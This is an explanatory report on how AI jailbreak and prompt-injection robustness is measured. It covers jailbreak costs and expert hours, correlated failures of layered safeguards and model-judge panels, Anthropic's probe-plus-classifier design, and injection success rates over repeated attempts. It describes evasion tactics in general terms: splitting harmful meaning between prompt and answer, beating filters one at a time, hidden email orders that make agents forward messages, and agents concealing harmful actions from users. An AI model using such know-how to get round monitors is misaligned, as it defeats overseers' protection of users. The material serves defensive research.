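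The expert's combinations were universal far more often than the random ones, at 77% compared with 6% on Grok 4.5 and 46% compared with 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert drew on past experience but did not adjust the combinations to any particular model, so someone who did could probably find more. Random search badly underestimated how weak the models were, but it was still a good guide to where they were weak. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, ranking by the expert's success rates gave almost the same order as ranking by the random ones (a correlation of 0.93).

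The counts are probably also too low. When people checked 600 answers, the automatic judges had missed 24% of the real successes and counted 2% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two weaker ones. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that an attack on Grok 4.5 that cost $58 worked in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this. The report counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes the threshold in at least one domain, and it reports none that passed it in biology on Grok 4.5.

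### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are the total spent on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In cyber alone, this average was $24 for Grok 4.5. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable, so the researchers also estimated the cost of trying combinations one at a time, testing each on eight requests and running a full test of about 100 requests on those that pass. This estimate also allows for many of the successful combinations being near-copies of each other. It comes to between $102 and $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. Without the eight-request test, it rises to as much as $954 and $6,200, respectively. The cost for Grok 4.5 in cyber therefore ranges from $24 to $954 depending on the method, but the ranking of the models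 stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

The $14,200 figure for the stronger models comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the 95% upper bound on the share of universal combinations is about 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average:

minimum average cost ≈ (cost of testing one combination) × 1,000/3.

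This is a bound on average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost. The true share could also be zero, in which case this kind of search would fail however much the attacker spent.

The bound is the same $14,200 for all 12 model-domain pairs in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. It therefore reflects the size of the test and cannot be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the researchers had tested 10,000 combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have been ten times as high.

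The leaderboard's most important limit is that it leaves out attacks that adapt to the target. It includes prompts rewritten by another model, but only if that model is never given the target's answer. The researchers excluded adaptive attacks because running a separate search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The $14,200 bound does not apply to the cost of an attack like that. FAR.AI therefore presents the test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure.

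FAR.AI's clean result for Claude Fable 5 is also compatible with Franco's 5% success rate. Franco's tree search wrote a new prompt for each request and covered many milder kinds of harm, while FAR.AI looked for one combination that worked across a whole high-risk domain. In cybersecurity, which both studies covered, the tree search succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Fable 5, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8.

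### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures a different kind of effort, the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about a fortyfold increase. The experts broke the older system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the newer system. The Institute expects novices to need far longer. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report.

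The improvement was very uneven. Davies, who works at the Institute, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took 30 minutes to break and others 5 hours. Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, since more capable models were barely more robust. In data from a public red-teaming competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

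Figures from 2026 suggest that experts can still break strong systems within a working day. The Decoder reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The contrast with the Institute's results is the clearest sign that passing a fixed test does not show how well a model will resist skilled attackers who adapt. It isn't proof, because OpenAI changed its safeguards between the Institute's tests and FAR.AI's. OpenAI says it fixed the attacks reported on GPT-5.6, although the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. For GPT-5.5, a configuration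 problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

The seven-hour figure from 2025 was for biology and the six-hour figure from 2026 was for cyber, so the two do not show that progress has stopped. Gleave estimates that a determined expert now needs weeks to break the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gleave doubted for a decade that anyone could solve the problem, but now thinks that defenders who use the right technology have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help over long conversations. Davies was less hopeful in December 2025, arguing that attackers had found more sophisticated methods each time defences improved.

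### Effort or success rate?

When attackers can keep going until they succeed, the attack success rate no longer distinguishes good defences from bad ones. The Institute's two systems both ended up with a universal jailbreak, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The difference was in the effort needed, which was much greater for one system than the other. Effort is also easier to relate to a real threat. A cost of $58 deters almost nobody, but most people acting alone couldn't produce a jailbreak that takes weeks of expert work.

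A success rate alone doesn't always answer this question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against known attacks. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much work a new attack would take, or how often the other safeguards around the model would stop it.

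Measures of effort have their own weaknesses. Dollar costs depend on the price of using the model and on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI's figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build. Expert hours depend on who the experts are, and a single search gives a very noisy estimate. If a breakthrough is equally likely in every hour of work, one seven-hour search is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says the Institute is working on better ones.

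An attack that takes little human time can still make many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that the automated attack GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short piece of text. On a commercial service, this would be far more conspicuous than an expert's few dozen careful attempts. A defence that limits queries could therefore stop GCG and hardly affect the expert.

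All of these figures describe the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it. The Institute's 10-minute result partly reflects this, because the expert only had to find and apply an attack that someone else had already published. A system that takes seven hours to break and a week to repair may therefore protect less well than one that takes three hours to break and an hour to repair.

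## Do several safeguards protect better than one?

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at another. Security engineers call this defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds. A second safeguard usually stops some extra attacks, but often far fewer than multiplying the two safeguards' miss rates would suggest, because safeguards tend to miss the same attacks.

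### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of 1%, or 1 attack in 10,000.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks are hard to detect. Each filter catches every easy attack and misses a random half of the hard ones. It still misses 1% of all attacks, so testing the filters separately gives the same results as before. But together they miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 0.5% of all attacks, or 50 times as many as if their misses were independent across all attacks.

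Each additional filter of this kind only halves the number of missed attacks instead of dividing it by 100, so getting down to 1 in 10,000 or fewer takes eight filters instead of two. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard to catch can send only those. With two filters, each of these attacks has a 25% chance of passing both, so sending three gives a 58% chance that at least one gets through.

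For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the general formula is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The term after the plus sign is the covariance of the errors. In the example, p₁p₂ is 0.01%, the covariance is 0.49% and ρ is about 0.5.

The share of attacks that two filters both miss cannot exceed the lower of their individual miss rates, so adding a filter cannot increase the misses on a fixed set of attacks. But the same individual rates are compatible with a wide range of joint miss rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both would be wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 5% if the weaker checker also made all of the better one's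 errors.

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the results outvote any one team's mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when this succeeds. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

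P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero and programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors never communicated. In the filter example, θ is 50% for hard attacks and 0 for easy ones, and its variance is 0.49%, the same as the covariance above.

This result applies to programs drawn from one pool. Two safeguards of different kinds can do better, because attacks that are hard for one to stop may be easy for the other. The covariance is then close to zero or negative.

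Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. In a million test cases, six versions never failed and the rest were each right more than 99% of the time. Yet several versions failed on the same case substantially more often than independence predicted, and on some cases eight failed at once. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would do little to reduce such shared failures.

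### How many votes a panel of models is worth

Many of today's monitors and judges are language models, and models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. One way to express this is the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as the actual panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

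Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

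All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. Kohli also tried other established ways of combining votes, including weighting the judges by accuracy, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a simulated panel of independent judges.

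*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found less correlation among weaker judges. The ten weaker judges were five small open-weight models, each given two styles of instructions, and they chose the better of two answers. Their average correlation was 0.206, and the panel was worth 3.51 independent votes. Three much more accurate judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a larger share of their mistakes in common. Their correlation was 0.56, and they were worth only 1.41 votes.

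Mixing strong and weak models can add independent votes without improving decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies alone. They warn that the effective number does not predict a majority vote's accuracy.

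How often two safeguards both miss an attack depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore measure how many attacks the pair misses together, rather than assume that a monitor from a different supplier will make different mistakes.

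All three studies used grading or fact-checking tasks in which nobody was trying to fool the judges. Their effective numbers describe an average of votes, whereas a stack of filters fails only when every filter misses the attack. So a figure like 2.18 shows that shared errors are common, but it cannot be converted into an attack success rate.

### Real safeguards in combination

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, and measured how often several safeguards missed the same action. The tests included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, such as deleting a database. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 fixed rules for detecting suspicious patterns in the text of the action.

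| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge but far more useful as an addition, because they missed different actions. Judges from different companies were correlated about as strongly as judges from the same company. Yang also found that improving one safeguard does not always improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by about 20%, but they stopped nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught the actions that the extra rules caught.

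The good result for the rules has two limits. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from areas they were not designed for, mostly cloud and software infrastructure. A safeguard that misses half of the attacks lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. Yang also tested a fixed set of actions, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

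Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used an attacker who knew the defence. They put seven safeguards around the small model Vicuna-7B and automatically searched for prompts that would defeat each safeguard and whole stacks. They also measured how often each defence refused harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
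|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Strongest of the six weaker safeguards | 65% | 20% |
| All six weaker safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six safeguards made no detectable difference to the attack success rate but more than tripled the refusals. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than this test produced, since their requests seldom resemble harmful ones, but the comparison still shows that extra safeguards can greatly increase refusals while adding almost no protection.

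Testing the safeguards separately made the combination look better than it was. When the researchers attacked each of the six weaker safeguards alone, 47% of the requests got past all six, but attacks on the full stack succeeded for 57%. The full stack also refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the instructions or the prompt that the model receives, so they can alter how the model and the other safeguards behave.

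Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna-7B came from differences in how hard it was to get each request answered without a defence. On Llama-2-7B, which has stronger safety training, the figure was 34%. Eckhardt and Lee described this variation in difficulty, which can make safeguards fail together even when their designs have nothing in common.

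The strength of a single layer also depends on the attack. One filter for improbable text blocked every prompt containing a known string of gibberish but none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the main attack. It let through 19% under another attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, even though that attack used only a thirtieth as much searching. If a stack relies mainly on one good safeguard, attackers' success rate against it can change just as much when they switch methods.

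Layered safeguards protect less if an attacker can beat them one at a time. Suppose two filters each let through a random 1% of attempts. An attacker who sees only that an attempt failed needs 10,000 attempts on average to pass both at once. If the system reveals which filter blocked the attempt, and the attacker can keep whatever beat the first filter while working on the second, the average falls to 200. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

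### Any flag, a majority or an average score

A developer with several monitors also has to decide how many must flag an exchange before the system blocks it. In a made-up example, three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges. The table compares independent errors with shared ones. In the shared case, 20% of attacks are hard, and each monitor misses a random half of them. Similarly, 2% of harmless exchanges look suspicious, and each monitor flags a random half of those.

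| Rule for blocking | Missed attacks, independent errors | Missed attacks, shared errors | False alarms per billion harmless exchanges, independent errors | False alarms per billion harmless exchanges, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 10% | 10% | 10 million | 10 million |
| Any flag blocks | 0.1% | 2.5% | 29.7 million | 17.5 million |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 10% | 298,000 | 10 million |
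| All three must flag | 27.1% | 17.5% | 1,000 | 2.5 million |

If a flag from any one monitor blocks an exchange, an attack has to get past every monitor, so this rule misses the fewest attacks. It also produces the most false alarms, since one mistaken monitor is enough to block a harmless exchange. When the monitors share errors, the rule misses more attacks but produces fewer false alarms, because the monitors often miss the same attacks and flag the same harmless exchanges.

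Majority voting looks like a good compromise when errors are independent, but in the shared case it does no better than a single monitor. At least two of the three monitors miss a hard attack half of the time, as often as one monitor does. Kohli's panel barely matched its best judge, which shows that this can happen with real models.

Over a billion exchanges, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If one exchange in a million is an attack, there would be about 1,000 attacks. With shared errors, the any-flag rule would catch about 975 of them, but it would also stop 17.5 million harmless exchanges, or roughly 18,000 for every attack caught. Reviewing each flagged exchange for one minute would take one person about 146 years of full-time work.

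Sending doubtful cases to a person is a safeguard only if someone is available to review them. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those 47 count as caught, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them.

Monitors often produce a score instead of a yes or no, and averaging the scores keeps information that voting discards. Suppose each monitor gives a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the threshold both for a single monitor to flag an exchange and for the system to block it based on the average. With scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, a majority vote would let the exchange through, but the average of 0.62 would block it. With scores of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05, the any-flag rule would block the exchange because one score is barely above the threshold, while the average of 0.22 would let it pass.

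Averaging also has a weakness, because an attacker who thoroughly fools one monitor can get through. If two monitors give 0.55 and the attacker pushes the third down to 0.05, the average falls to 0.38 and the attack succeeds, even though a majority of the monitors flagged it.

These rules are hard to compare unless they produce the same number of false alarms. A developer can make each of the three monitors flag fewer exchanges, so that the any-flag rule also stops only 1% of harmless ones, but then each monitor will miss more attacks. The best rule is the one that misses the fewest attacks at a false-alarm rate users will accept.

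### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines its safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that uses both escalation and averaging. The system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

It replaced a simpler design with one classifier that checked the user's prompt and another that checked the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples written from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this design cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak.

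Further testing showed that attackers could get past the two classifiers by dividing the harmful meaning between the prompt and the answer so that neither looked harmful alone. Adding more classifiers that read only one side would not have helped, since none of them would have seen both. Cunningham and colleagues instead introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so they looked for ways to avoid using it on every exchange.

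The final system works in three steps:

1. A probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. The probe is a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activations. The model has already calculated these activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. The system smooths the score over neighbouring pieces of text, so that one odd word does not stop an answer.
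2. If the score passes a fairly low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads both the prompt and the answer. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

Because the probe only sends exchanges to the classifier, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. In a billion exchanges, it would send on about 55 million, and the whole system would refuse about 500,000. If the system blocked everything the probe flagged, it would refuse all 55 million.

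The escalation step saves money but catches no extra attacks, because an attack that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the classifier. Combining the probe's and classifier's scores does improve security. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers that read only text. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose how to weight the scores using the same exchanges on which they measured success, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well.

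This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that errors from activation probes were as correlated as errors from text answers, because they paired probes with probes and text with text. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a text classifier, which is closer to Yang's combination of fixed rules and a model judge.

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, which is 87% below the original system's 0.38%. Two intermediate versions in the same paper had slightly lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, and the new system's main advantage over them is that it costs less. It adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model and is about 40 times cheaper than using the exchange classifier on everything.

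### What the red-teaming found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would work on all eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak met this standard on all eight questions.

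One attack, discovered after 30 hours, did succeed on more than five of the eight questions. Many people would call that universal. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain, and six out of eight would just reach the 75% threshold that the AI Security Leaderboard uses. The result is still strong, but "no universal jailbreak" is compatible with an attack having worked on most of the questions.

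A similar result for an earlier version, which used two text classifiers in sequence, did not hold up. Participants in the paid programme made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar break of the final system, but the earlier case shows that the results of such tests depend heavily on who is attacking.

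The number of successful attacks is also too small to rank the versions reliably. The original design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts (0.019 per thousand), and the final system had one in 198,000 (0.005 per thousand). But that single success is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the original design's rate. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some tests. The tests on recorded attacks are better evidence that combining a probe with a classifier helps, while the red-teaming shows that the whole system is hard for motivated people to break.

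### Verdicts that an attacker can retry

Two safeguards with similar designs can perform very differently under repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared a self-check, in which the protected model judges a request and answers it in a single response, with a separate classifier that screens the request first. They disguised 100 harmful requests as programming tasks and tried each one 100 times.

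On the model Gemma-2-9B, the self-check stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so the classifier let through about 22 times as many. The self-check's large advantage on single attempts disappeared over 100 attempts, when the attack succeeded at least once on 12 of the 100 requests with the self-check and on 10 with the classifier. That difference is small enough to be chance.

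The reason is that the two safeguards' failures were spread differently across requests. The self-check let through about 20 of the 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 requests, so each of those requests succeeded fewer than twice in 100 attempts on average. The classifier let through about 440 attempts on only 10 requests, or 44 per request. Most requests never got past the classifier, however often Zhang and colleagues repeated them, while a few usually did. With more attempts, more requests would probably get past the self-check, because its failures were rare and scattered.

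A self-check behaves this way because its verdict is part of the model's answer, which varies randomly between attempts. An attacker who resends a prompt may therefore get a different verdict. A separate classifier without this randomness always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so resending a blocked prompt doesn't help the attacker.

To measure the effect of this randomness, Zhang and colleagues set the protected model's temperature to 0. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, first at the normal temperature and then at 0. The separate model judge is SelfDefend, which uses a different model, always at temperature 0, to check whether the request is harmful.

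| Protected model | No defence | Self-check | Separate model judge | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 | 10 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 | 9 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 | 9 → 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 | not tested |

Removing the randomness helped the self-check much more than it helped the other defences, so most of its failures on the three smaller models came from retrying. On the largest model, the difference between the self-check and the separate judge could be due to chance. The self-check lost fewer requests than the separate judge on Gemma and Qwen, even at the normal temperature.

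Using the same model to answer and to screen is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested a self-check that asks the protected model for its verdict in a separate step after it has answered. This check was less sensitive to the change in temperature on all three models they tried it on. They therefore recommend keeping the screening separate from the answering and removing the randomness from the verdict. They did not measure how many harmless requests this would block, or how much time and money the extra step would take.

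The numbers in the table also overstate the danger, since many of the successful answers were vague. In a related run on Gemma with the self-check, the attack succeeded on 15 requests, but only one of the answers contained usable details. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 67 successful answers did.

A fixed verdict still doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the separate classifier lost 13 requests when every attempt used the same prompt, but 57 when the wording varied. Varying the wording made little difference to the self-check, whose losses rose from 67 to 74. Verdicts can also vary at temperature 0. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical inputs to a model judge at that setting, 4.7% of the pairs of verdicts disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

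The self-check and the classifier have different weaknesses, so combining them looks promising. The classifier stopped most of the repeated disguised prompts that beat the self-check. The self-check did better against random changes to undisguised requests, letting through 3 requests compared with the classifier's 16. But when disguised requests had varied wording, 74 of the 100 got past the self-check and 57 got past the classifier, so at least 31 must have got past each safeguard on its own. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two together, so nobody yet knows how many of those requests would get past the pair.

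## Can a defence hold no matter how many attempts are made?

Most of the safeguards described so far lower the chance p that an attempt succeeds, which delays a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. A few defences make a whole class of failures impossible. For those failures p is zero, so making more attempts doesn't improve the attacker's chance of success.

Such a guarantee can still be wrong, for instance because the software that enforces it has a bug, but the chance that it is wrong doesn't grow with the number of attempts. If there is a 2% chance that the software has an exploitable bug, the risk from that bug is at most 2% even after a million attempts, whereas if a million independent attempts each had a 2% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The value of a guarantee depends on which failures it covers and what it assumes.

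### How strangers' text reaches an AI agent

AI agents need such guarantees more than chatbots do because of prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's report on how it tested the model) gives an example in which an attacker sends an email with hidden text that reads like an order to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

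An agent that reads web pages and messages from many strangers can face many such attempts. Suppose it reads 100 items a day and one of them contains an injection with a 0.1% chance of success. Over a year, the chance that at least one injection works is 31%. The user probably won't notice the failed injections, since the agent ignores the hidden text and finishes its task.

The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim either. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Many of these agents run on the same model, so the attempts are not independent, and an email that fools one agent will probably fool others.

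Successful attacks can be just as hard to see. In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest, reports that 8,648 of more than 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. In the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the agent had to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so a victim would have received the result they asked for.

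### Success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the earlier and larger contest, in which participants competed for cash on Gray Swan's online arena. In one successful attack, an assistant disclosed another patient's medical records. The researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming). Nearly all the agents they tested on it broke their rules for most behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

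Later models did better on ART, though at first repeated attacks still often succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate with 100 attempts would have been 99%, so these scenarios also differed greatly in difficulty. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026, gives that model's rate as 0.1% with one attempt and still close to zero with 100.

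Anthropic has since moved to a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports results for up to 15 attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer version in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), so even the Fable 5.1 figures describe a model that is one version old.

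Fable 5.1 did very well, with only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs (0.07%), but so few successes leave the true rate uncertain. If the runs were independent, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The chance of at least one success also rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign yet of levelling off. At a constant 0.07% per attempt, an attacker would have a 7% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and an even chance within about 1,000.

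Rates like these can change even when the model does not. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts, based on the model's July 2026 system card. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists Opus 5 at 4.8%. The later test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and an older model answered some requests, as it would for users.

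Few developers publish the data needed for such comparisons. In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models from four companies and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### When a better filter only buys time

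Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic ran the test with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect what an agent receives from its tools before the agent acts on it.

| Model (with reasoning) | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
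|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

On Opus 5, the probes stopped four out of five attacks that would otherwise have worked, but they didn't reduce the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. With 200 independent attempts, an attacker needs only a 1.5% chance per attempt to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A safeguard has to push the success rate per attempt well below 1.5% before it makes much difference to an attacker this persistent.

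Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and they risk detection if they try 200 times. The probes would therefore help more in ordinary use than the scenario counts suggest.

In this test, a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on diverted requests, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 2,826 may have been easier to handle, since the classifier had let them through, but the result still shows how a safeguard against one danger can expose users to another.

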